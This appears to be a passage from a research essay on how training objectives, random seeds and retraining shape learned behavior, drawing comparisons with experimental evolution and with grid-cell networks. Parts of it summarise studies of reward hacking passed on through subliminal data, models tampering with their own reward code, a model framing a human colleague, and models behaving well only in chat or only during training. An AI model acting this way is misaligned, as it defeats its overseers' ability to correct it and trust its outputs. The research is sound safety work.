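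The argument assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that this is required in practice. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a preference can also pass between models with different starting weights, though the effect is usually tiny. They ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models, each comparing the student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points.

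Researchers also disagree about the role of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in Qwen2.5-7B when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but was only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary in every case.

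Some of the signal that transfers the trait is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues measured how often the biased teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo models. A person could calculate these frequencies but would never notice them by reading the lists.

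More serious traits can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that tended to hack generated numbers, and students trained only on those numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of test episodes, averaged over three seeds.

Two matched datasets may therefore differ in more than the feature a researcher can see. Some of the difference in behavior may come from the models that wrote the data, as with OLMo 3's sycophancy. This could affect the comparison between insecure and secure code, where the answers differ, but not the class-request comparison, where both datasets contain the same answers.

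### What replicate runs add

Chance can greatly affect how a fine-tuned model generalizes. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% correct. On a harder set where the subject and object change places, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

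*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the models into two groups, one that used grammar with some success and another that seemed to rely mainly on which words the sentences shared. The two groups also occupied separate low regions of the loss, so a direct path from one solution to the other would pass through worse ones. Both strategies did almost equally well on the training task, and small random differences apparently determined which one a model learned.

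The random seed still matters a great deal in recent models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with ordinary data. When asked its name in the format used for those facts, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten inoculated models with different seeds. Without a system prompt, inoculation suppressed the behavior in nine models and failed in the tenth. When a system prompt only asked for funny role-playing, the behavior returned in up to 90% of answers from some of the nine and in none from others.

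Two runs of Golechha and colleagues' Olmo-7B, which had also trained on documents about reward hacking, framed a human colleague in 65% and 39% of attempts, an average of 52%. The standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points if the 200 attempts were treated as independent, but it is 13 points if each run is treated as one result. Even the 13-point figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only two runs.

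Jose and Stastny analyze their results by run, using a permutation test. If the synthetic documents made no difference, every way of dividing the nine runs into groups of five and four would be equally likely. There are 126 ways, and the actual division was the most extreme, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs in each group, the same test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1. Many fine-tuning studies use three seeds or fewer, so this test couldn't establish a difference between their datasets, however large it was.

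When a model writes the training data, some replicates of a fine-tuning experiment should start with new data. In subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the numbers in the training data mattered much more than the seed used in training, so replicates that reuse a single dataset would understate how much results vary.

If the runs within each group agree and the two groups differ, the behavior tracks the objective. Agreement within one group is much weaker evidence, since the behavior may come from the starting model or the training algorithm. Close agreement among the 100 BERT models on the ordinary test didn't show that they had learned the same strategy.

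If runs on the same dataset produce different behaviors, this suggests that the objective favors none of them strongly and that chance determines which one a model learns, but the objective may still change the odds. If a behavior appears in two of ten runs with one dataset and eight of ten with another, it tracks the data even though neither dataset determines the result. Averaging over the runs would hide the differences between them, because individual models may not behave like the average.

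Seeds can also differ in statistical significance while agreeing in direction. Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment inconsistent in three of their open models because it was significant with only one of two seeds, but in all three the effect had the same direction with both seeds. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps between insecure and secure training were 0.99 and 2.06 points on the ten-point scale, and only the second was significant. Qwen3-235B, which they count as consistent, had gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. The Llama runs may therefore show a real effect that was measured less precisely.

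## Training against a behavior that is already learned

Most of the experiments so far trained fresh copies of a starting model under different objectives. But a developer who finds an unwanted behavior in a finished model usually trains that same model further, either penalizing the behavior or no longer rewarding it. A penalty can suppress a habit from pretraining as well as one from fine-tuning, and a suppressed habit may come back. So if the behavior disappears, that doesn't show that the earlier training caused it or that it is gone for good.

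In the ideal model of training, reversing the reward exactly undoes its effect. The first round multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr). If a second round starts from the trained model and gives each answer a reward of −r at the same β, it multiplies that probability by e^(−βr), and the two factors cancel.

If the reward becomes constant, the result depends on which reference model the KL term measures distance from. The behavior stays the same if the reference is the newly trained model, but the KL term fully restores the original behavior if the reference is still the starting model.

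A penalty on the behavior itself may undo only part of the earlier training. In the example with warm and cold answers, a penalty that returned agreement to its starting level would still leave the model warmer than it was before training.

### Flies back in their ancestors' environment

Biologists call this kind of experiment reverse evolution. Teotónio and Rose (2000), in *Variation in the reversibility of evolution*, returned 25 populations of fruit flies to a common ancestral environment for 50 generations. The populations had spent at least 100 generations under selection for surviving starvation, or for reproducing at the beginning, middle or end of their lifespan, according to Wells (2000) in *History matters*.

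Some traits returned fully to their original values. Others didn't change significantly, or changed quickly at first and then stalled. Hybrid populations were no more likely to return, which suggests that a lack of genetic variation wasn't what prevented it. Wells reports that the pressure to reverse seemed to depend on the state each population had evolved into.

An incomplete return shows that the present environment hadn't fully determined the trait by the time of the measurement. The trait may still have been under selection, because it may do little harm in the old environment, or other traits may have changed in ways that make it useful there. A complete return doesn't show selection for the trait itself, since a correlated response can disappear along with the trait that caused it.

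The result also depends on how long the new conditions last, and a test that ends early may show only a partial return. *Beyond fixation* describes fly populations that were switched from selection for early reproduction to selection for late reproduction, or the reverse. After about 6 generations in one direction and 15 in the other, the timing of their development was intermediate. By about 64 and 182 generations, it matched that of populations with a long history under the new conditions.

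Joshi, Castillo and Mueller (2003), in *The contribution of ancestry, chance, and past and ongoing selection*, studied five fly populations that had lived for 65 generations in crowded vials, eventually with about 1,500 larvae in each, and five controls that had lived with about 80 per vial. The crowded larvae had evolved to eat about 15 bites per minute faster. The experimenters then split each of the ten populations in two, keeping one half crowded and the other at moderate density. This let them compare flies taken out of crowded conditions with flies that had never been crowded.

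For the first six generations, only the flies' past conditions affected how fast they ate. By generation 20, past conditions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in feeding rate, and current conditions for 41%. Populations with a crowded past still ate faster than the rest, but only by 1.5 bites per minute. Joshi and colleagues interpret the fast and complete return to slower eating as evidence that eating fast puts flies at a disadvantage when food is plentiful.

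When a trait has no such disadvantage, it may persist after it stops being useful. For example, attempts to reduce antibiotic resistance by using the drugs less have sometimes failed. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* reports a case where resistance did decline. After China banned the antibiotic colistin from animal feed in 2017, colistin resistance in *E. coli* sampled from people fell from 19% to 5%. The paper's full title indicates that reversion is less likely when later mutations compensate for the harm resistance does to the bacteria.

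How quickly a trait is lost can help show whether it was penalized or just no longer rewarded. *Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria* compared revived water fleas from the 1980s, when their water was rich in nutrients, with others from the 2000s, when it was cleaner. The later fleas were much less resistant to toxic bacteria, with no overlap in resistance between the two groups. Random drift should take much longer to produce such a loss, so the paper concludes that selection had acted against resistance.

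A trait can also return without the genes behind it fully returning. In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation* (Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues, 2009), flies completely recovered their adaptation to the ancestral environment in 50 generations, but the frequencies of their gene variants only partly recovered. In a more extreme example, from *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, an enzyme accumulated 26 mutations as it evolved a new function. When it evolved its old function again, only five of these mutations reverted and nine new ones appeared, so it differed from the original at 28 positions, two more than before.

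### Removing sycophancy with synthetic data

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early counterpart in language models, using Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, versions of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than the PaLM model it came from. The experiment also tested the Flan-PaLM models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums when the user gave no opinion, but all the models tended to accept them when the user agreed with them.

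To train this behavior away, Wei and colleagues turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, but the target answer depended only on whether the claim was true. Like scattering the coins in CoinRun, this separated two things that might otherwise go together, in this case the user's opinion and the correct answer.

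They also removed claims the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the target answers look like random agreement and disagreement, so the model can't learn the intended rule. They then mixed the remaining data with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of 5 to 1 and trained for 1,000 steps.

On the opinion questions, agreement fell by 4.7% to 10.0% depending on the model, and by 8.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. If the 8.8% and the earlier 26.0% are both percentage points, as they appear to be, the new training removed only about a third of the agreement that instruction tuning had added to that model. The larger models began to reject almost all the false sums, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims were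 true.

Most of the change on the sums came within 500 steps. This isn't very surprising, because the larger models could already identify the sums as false and only had to stop agreeing with the user. On the opinion questions, agreement with the user fell for about 1,000 steps, then slowly rose again as the same training continued. A mixture with 16% synthetic data was enough to change the larger models' answers to the sums, but agreement on the opinion questions kept falling as the proportion increased.

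The sums have a weakness as a test, because a model that always contradicted the user would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognize those as true even without a user's opinion. The researchers also didn't retrain the improved models to see how easily the sycophancy would return.

Later work has produced larger reductions, such as the one Blank and colleagues achieved in 2026 by reversing preference labels. But a model that almost never gives in to an objection may only be suppressing the tendency.

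### Removing one behavior and testing for another

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training away a mild form of gaming would also remove a more serious one. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery of users' political views, and then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had skipped the series never did in 100,000. Training the model not to game the early tasks reduced this reward tampering but didn't end it.

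The comparison with the model that skipped the series shows that the later training didn't fully remove the effect of the gaming tasks. Without that comparison, a low rate of tampering after retraining might have looked normal for such a model.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar gap in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made them behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned when working as agents. More varied safety training was more effective. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues uncovered emergent misalignment by asking for answers as Python strings, when it had also seemed absent on the usual questions. A model that recognizes training may comply only during training, so researchers must also check whether any change in behavior holds outside it.

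### When the mechanism survives

Species often keep much of the machinery for making a body part they have lost through evolution. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) describes how experimenters induced chickens to begin growing teeth, which birds lost long ago. The early signals for making teeth still work in birds, partly because feathers and scales use some of the same ones. But the teeth have no enamel or dentine, because the genes for those have decayed. The paper explains that natural selection can speed up the loss of a harmful trait, whereas a harmless one decays slowly through random mutations.

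A neural network may be under even less pressure to lose an unused mechanism, because keeping it uses no food or energy that could affect the reward. Training may leave the mechanism mostly intact unless it interferes with the new task or the algorithm pulls all weights toward zero.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small networks whose abilities they could control. During pretraining, a network learned to count certain letters in a string, most often *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, often using strings in which *b* appeared one more time than *a*. A network could solve these by counting *a* and adding one.

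Networks that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining learned this shortcut. They did badly when asked to count *a* again, but a simple classifier could still recover the number of *a*'s from their internal activations. In networks fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old performance and damaged the new. Jain and colleagues use the term *wrapper* for a small change like this on top of an ability that is still there.

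Retraining the networks to count *a* took between 100 and 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting *b*, and about 3,000 when it had included very little. A comparison network that had originally learned to count *b*, not *a*, needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger of two learning rates. The old ability therefore made relearning faster, but much less so in the networks that used the shortcut.

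Fine-tuning can damage an old ability as well as hide it behind a wrapper, depending on how strongly it changes the weights. At the larger learning rate, the classifier became clearly worse at reading the old count from networks that had little training in counting *b*.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues used language models that write simple children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them with three methods to stop doing so, and then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist during the final training stage, for models fine-tuned at the larger learning rate.

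| How the model stopped writing twists | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful to compare. Both models start at 12%, so they look equally unable to write twists if judged only by their output. After 30 steps of retraining, the model that used to write them is at 56% and the control is at 31%. The difference is gone by step 3,000, so measuring only at the end of retraining would miss it.

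These percentages may come from very few stories, though. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 stories per entry. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The training loss is stronger evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

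### Drifting back toward pretraining

In the story experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the old behavior back in. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return toward their pretrained behavior under further training in general, a property they call *elasticity*. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one. In the model, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness:

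size of dataset × change in fit to that dataset ≈ constant

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a small disturbance should worsen the fit to the fine-tuning data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The proof assumes that the model is an ideal compressor trained on all the datasets together, and that the data has a particular statistical form. Real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and leaves out most of the pretraining data, so the theorem doesn't directly describe it. Much of the argument therefore depends on the experiments.

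Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes large (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that models return to an earlier state more easily than they move to a later one. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so if the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training on those could give a lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

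In another experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either positive movie reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior scored better at first, but they quickly lost their advantage and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed. The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

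So a stronger initial result isn't necessarily more durable. It's less clear that the models were returning to their pretrained state, because the second stage trained them directly toward the opposite behavior. A better test would be to train the models further on data unrelated to either behavior and measure whether their answers move toward those of the pretrained model.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity to explain why later fine-tuning so easily undoes safety training. It argues that a more thoroughly aligned model is further from its stable pretrained state, and so is pulled back toward it more strongly. If so, elasticity should help a behavior learned in pretraining return after it is trained away, but should help remove a behavior that a reward created later.

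### Speed, recovery and a model that never learned

Not seeing a behavior in a test is weak evidence that training removed it. Suppose half of a model's answers show a behavior, and training with β = 1 gives those answers a penalty of 5. Under the ideal formula, the share falls to 0.7%, so there is about an even chance that a test of 100 answers will include none. If a later reward of 5 cancels the penalty, the behavior returns to half of all answers. The same reward would raise a behavior that started in 1 in 100,000 answers to only about 0.15%.

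A few remaining examples of the behavior may be enough to explain fast recovery, so fast recovery alone doesn't prove that a hidden mechanism survived. To show that it did, researchers need evidence like the internal counts and deleted neurons in Jain and colleagues' work. Under either explanation, fast recovery is a bad sign for a developer who wants to know whether the behavior will return.

How quickly training removes the behavior is also informative, if the researcher knows how strong the penalty was and how often the model tried something else. Suppose 99.9% of answers show the behavior and GRPO compares 16 answers at a time. About 98% of groups will contain no alternative to reward, so removal may be slow even when the penalty is large. Fast removal under a small penalty suggests that the model already had a good alternative, as the larger Flan-PaLM models did for false sums.

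The design that Joshi and colleagues used for flies works here too. Researchers can take two copies of a starting model, teach the behavior to one, and then start replicate training runs from each copy, half with the penalty and half without it.

| History | What the runs are for |
|---|---|
| Taught, then penalized | Measuring removal and recovery |
| Taught, then trained without a penalty | Finding how much the behavior fades anyway |
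| Never taught, then penalized | Finding how far the penalty lowers the behavior in a model without that history |
| Never taught, then trained without a penalty | Measuring the normal rate and the normal speed of learning |

All the models then get the same short training that rewards the behavior. One way to summarize the result is the share of relearning time that the earlier experience saves:

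saving = 1 − (steps for the penalized model) / (steps for the never-taught, penalized model)

A saving of zero means that having learned the behavior before gives no advantage, and a saving of one means that the behavior comes back immediately. As a rough example, the 3,000 and 4,500 steps in the counting experiment give a saving of one third, although the comparison network there had not gone through a penalty. A saving of zero would be much better evidence that the behavior was removed than a test after the penalty in which the behavior doesn't appear.

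A model that has never learned sycophancy is hard to find because pretraining text contains so much flattery. The nearest substitute is a copy that skipped the training stage under study. If that copy learns sycophancy as fast as the penalized model does, the stage left no detectable advantage, and any remaining tendency probably comes from pretraining. If the penalized model learns much faster, the earlier training still has an effect, even if neither model flattered anyone in earlier tests.

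## Human-like traits in networks trained on different tasks

Neuroscientists ask a similar question about brains. They know, for example, that people are bad at recognizing upside-down faces, but they can't rerun evolution or someone's childhood under other conditions to find out why. They can instead train artificial networks on different tasks and see which networks develop the same weakness.

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) propose asking when networks optimized for a task have the same behavioral and neural traits as people performing it. If a trait appears in networks trained on one task but not in similar networks trained on others, the brain may well have it because evolution or learning optimized the brain for that task.

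### Recognizing faces

Human face recognition has several well-known quirks. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces much more than recognition of most other things, and people make more mistakes with faces of races they have seen less often. Psychologists have long taken such quirks as evidence that the brain handles faces in a special way. In 2023, Dobs and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the quirks come from learning to tell people apart, by training image-recognition networks on three tasks.

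| What the network learned to name | Faces in training | Human-like quirks |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the picture | Many | Yes |
| The category of an object | Not a category | No |
| The category of an object, with "face" as one more category | As many as in the first row | No |

The last row is the most informative because the first two alone don't rule out that the quirks come from seeing a lot of faces. The network in the last row saw just as many faces but only had to detect them, and it didn't develop the quirks. So the quirks depend on having to distinguish one face from another.

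In a further experiment, a network trained to distinguish cars did worse on upside-down cars, so the inversion effect isn't specific to faces. In another, networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. The effect therefore tracks two parts of the objective: the need for fine distinctions and the orientation of the training pictures.

Dobs, Kanwisher and others had used the same approach in 2022 to ask why the brain has separate regions for faces and objects. They trained networks to recognize both without reserving any part for either, and the networks developed largely separate systems for the two. In MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher concludes that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like." This goes a little beyond the experiment, which shows that training tends to find a divided solution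 in networks of this type but doesn't rule out a different solution that works equally well.

### Locating sounds

The face study mainly changed what the networks had to report, while Francl and McDermott (2022) kept the task the same and changed the training environment. Their networks received sound through simulated human ears and had to report where it came from. After training in virtual rooms with echoes, background noise and natural sounds, the networks located sounds accurately and shared many traits with human listeners. They used differences in timing and loudness between the two ears, gave extra weight to the beginning of a sound, and had trouble when several sounds played at once.

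Francl and McDermott then trained other networks without echoes, without background noise, or on artificial sounds. In each case, the networks behaved less like people. Learning to locate sounds therefore isn't enough to explain human hearing, which also depends on the conditions in which people locate them. Echoes, for example, plausibly explain the extra weight on the beginnings of sounds. Sound that travels straight from its source arrives before its echoes, so in a room the first few milliseconds are the most reliable guide to direction, while without echoes the rest of the sound would be just as reliable.

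A network trained in a simpler environment may behave less like people just because the test sounds are unfamiliar. A specific change that the explanation predicts, such as less weight on the beginnings of sounds after echo-free training, is therefore better evidence than a general loss of human-like behavior.

### Networks that learned to track their position

The method has led to a long dispute over grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of the mammalian brain. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many points in a room that form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each point has six neighbors arranged in a hexagon. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, typically fire in only one or a few places.

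Animals can keep track of where they are by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration. Mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at it. This suggested that grid cells exist because they are a good way to do path integration, and that a network trained on the task would develop them too.

Cueva and Wei (2018) reported the first such result in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Their network of 100 interconnected units received an animal's speed and direction at each moment and had to output its x and y coordinates. Some units developed grid-like firing, but the shape of the grid depended on the shape of the enclosure. Square enclosures tended to produce rectangular grids, whereas real rats have triangular ones even in a square box. Cueva and Wei pointed out that the rats had presumably lived in enclosures of other shapes, and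 suggested raising some in a single square one, which would be a retraining test on living animals.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network. However, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that these patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and showed how to get clear hexagons.

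Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to report position as the activity of simulated place cells, each most active at its own spot in the room, instead of as two coordinates. In the simplest version, a cell's target activity was a smooth bump around its spot. In a "center-surround" version, a ring of negative values surrounded the bump. They tried both versions with and without requiring the activity of the network's internal units to be non-negative.

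| Target for each place cell | Internal activity | Pattern in the internal units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | Positive or negative | Square grid |
| Bump with negative surround | Positive or negative | Irregular |
| Bump with negative surround | Never negative | Hexagonal grid |

Three quite different kinds of network gave these results. One of them didn't do path integration, but received place-cell activity as input and had no information about movement.

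### Changing the target in 11,000 networks

If path integration produces grid cells, they should appear however the network reports its position. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different output codes, architectures and training settings. They concentrated on settings like those that had already produced grid cells. A network passed the task if its position could be read out to within 10 cm in a 2.2 m square room. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure.

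Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few developed anything like grid cells. In those few, the grid-like cells depended on how the network's output encoded position.

| Output code | Grid cells |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Polar coordinates | No |
| Simple bumps | No |
| One particular center-surround shape | Yes, with suitable settings |
| The same shape, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

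The last row matters because the firing fields of real place cells vary in width, and many of these cells fire in more than one place. Networks trained on this more realistic code tracked their position as accurately as the other networks.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers who had never heard of grid cells would have been very unlikely to discover them by training networks on path integration. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete adds that relaxing any of the special requirements on the output makes grid cells much less likely to appear.

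The first row seems to conflict with Cueva and Wei, whose network did output x and y. Their grids were mostly not hexagonal and repeated only a few times across the room, so a strict measure might not have counted them. Their loss also included a penalty on the units' activity, meant to represent the energy that firing uses. The 2022 paper doesn't list such a penalty among the settings it varied, so the penalty could be another reason for the difference.

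### How the output code favors a grid

A simplified version of the theory by Sorscher and colleagues shows why the shape of the target matters so much. Let P be a table of the target activity, with one row for each position in the room and one column for each place cell. Let g be a list of one internal unit's activity at every position, scaled so that gᵀg = 1. If the network has to reconstruct P from g as well as possible, its error is

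‖P − ggᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀPPᵀg

so the best g is the one that makes gᵀPPᵀg largest. The matrix PPᵀ records how similar the target code is at each pair of positions. The experimenter fixes it before training starts, and movement appears nowhere in the formula.

When this similarity depends only on the distance between two positions, the best patterns are waves across the room, and the target determines which wavelength is best. Suppose the target is a central bump with height a and width s, minus a wider bump with height b and width t. The strength of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

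(as² e^(−s²k²/2) − bt² e^(−t²k²/2))²

A frequency of zero (k = 0) means a flat pattern with no repetition. Without a surround (b = 0), the flat pattern is the strongest. If the surround is twice as wide as the center and the center is four times as high, the two terms cancel exactly at k = 0, and the strongest wave has a wavelength of about 6.5 times the center's width. With the same widths but equal heights, the terms don't cancel, and the flat pattern is about 100 times as strong as the strongest repeating one. When a repeating wave is strongest, the rule against negative activity favors combining three waves at 60-degree angles, which makes a hexagonal grid.

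The papers that introduced the center-surround target described it as the difference between two bumps of equal height. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code instead scaled each bump to sum to one across the place cells, which makes the two nearly cancel at k = 0. When they trained networks on the equal-height version, no grids appeared.

They also trained 1,086 networks with height ratios in the range where the theory allows grids. Only one had better grid scores than networks trained on the original code's target. Its ratio was 3.57, close to the 4 in the calculation above, but its two replicate runs failed. So the right target makes grids possible but doesn't guarantee them.

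The spacing of the grid depends on the target width the researchers chose, so it isn't a real prediction about brains. The calculation shows that doubling the width doubles the best wavelength, and the spacing in the trained networks did increase with the width.

### What belongs to the objective

These networks all learned path integration, but their training objectives can still differ because the way the target represents position is part of the objective. This difference is easy to miss when a description names only the task. OLMo 3's preference data had a similar hidden part, because the labels depended on which model had written each answer.

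To find out which part of the objective produces a trait, researchers need to keep the named task while varying the other choices, as the 2022 sweep did. They also need to remove the named task while keeping the other choices. Sorscher and colleagues did this with a network that received no movement information, and it still produced hexagons.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also removed path integration. Their network had no memory and estimated its position from a single image, but its units still developed grid-like firing. They interpret this as evidence that grids are a generally useful way to represent space. However, the network was trained on a place-cell target like the one Banino and colleagues used, and that target could also explain the grids. In a separate experiment with a path-integrating network, the grids disappeared when the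 place cells covered only part of the room, although the network still learned its task.

Training settings that aren't part of the objective can also affect what a network learns. Li and colleagues got hexagonal patterns only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each update. Faster training produced four-sided patterns. Someone who compared two tasks at different learning rates could easily mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the task.

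### The reply and the counter-reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the criticism in late 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), they took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already contained the new results. They also maintained that grids are robust to changes in the width of the center-surround target, and that simple bumps can produce them too.

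The reply tested widths from 11 to 13 cm, while the 2022 study had tested 8 to 20 cm. The critics repeated their wider sweep with networks as large as those in the reply, and the grids still disappeared at many widths. Both results can be correct, since a pattern may be stable within a narrow range and vanish outside it.

On the second point, the reply included code that produced square grids from simple bumps. The code used a more complicated network with 50% dropout, which randomly switches off half of a layer's units at each training step. The critics found that the grids disappeared when they reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or the optimizer, though the networks still tracked their position.

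The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper states that center-surround outputs are essential and that the existence of grid cells doesn't by itself imply path integration. But one of the paper's highlights mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing, which is the kind of summary the critics object to. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a center-surround target is a reasonable assumption about the brain or a way of building in the result the model is supposed to explain.

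Comparisons with brain recordings haven't settled which task the brain evolved to perform. Sorscher and colleagues found that their trained networks predicted the activity of rat neurons almost as well as another rat's neurons did. But random patterns with the same averages and correlations as the rat data predicted that activity about equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks do well on such tests largely because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. If they're right, a high score is only weak evidence that the brain evolved to perform the network's task.

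### Where the question stands in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the whole literature. They don't think sensitivity to settings rules out the original theory, because the brain could have the right settings. They see a bigger problem in the fact that nobody has observed center-surround place cells, and more realistic place cells don't produce grids in this framework.

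They nevertheless conclude that path integration is part of the explanation, because it accounts for how the grids align. Real grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the grids have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in their position. This makes it easy to update a position, since a step north always shifts activity from one cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is. Networks trained only to represent place-cell activity can produce hexagonal grids, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding path integration gives them the same orientation. Asking whether path integration produces grid cells was therefore too coarse, because different parts of the objective are responsible for different features of the cells.

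Rats also have several modules with different spacings, but most trained networks develop only one. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the number of modules depends on how the loss rewards telling positions apart. With what they call a linear loss, a network can keep reducing the loss by further separating its representations of positions that it already distinguishes well. With a nonlinear loss, separating two representations stops helping once they are far enough apart, so the network improves the ones it still confuses. They calculated the best code for each combination of loss and task, using a small number of neurons.

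| Loss | Path integration required | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | Place cells |
| Linear | Yes | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | No | Cells that fire in several scattered places |
| Nonlinear | Yes | Several modules of grid cells |

This design is much better than training on path integration alone because it varies the named task and another part of the objective separately. Neither change alone produces several modules. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, however, place cells are the best code in all four cases.

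Dorrell helped develop the nonlinear loss, so the review isn't a neutral assessment of it. But a group that included Schaeffer has since trained networks with this loss, without using place cells as a target, and obtained several modules.

It's still unclear whether the grid cells in ordinary trained networks do the path integration. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, it became much worse at tracking position, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. Later studies covered by the review found that such networks can do path integration without their grid cells, using units that fire in parallel bands across the room. One explanation is that the band cells track position along separate directions, and the network then combines them into grids because the output code favors grids. Removing the grid cells could then impair the network's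 position output even if the band cells still tracked position correctly.

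## Comparisons across training stages and released models

Few people can retrain a commercial chat model, so many beliefs about what training does come from comparing existing models. Researchers compare a *base model*, which has only gone through pretraining, with the chat model built on it, and users compare this week's chatbot with last week's. These comparisons cover real training pipelines, but none of them isolates a change in the objective.

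### Do base models already agree with users?

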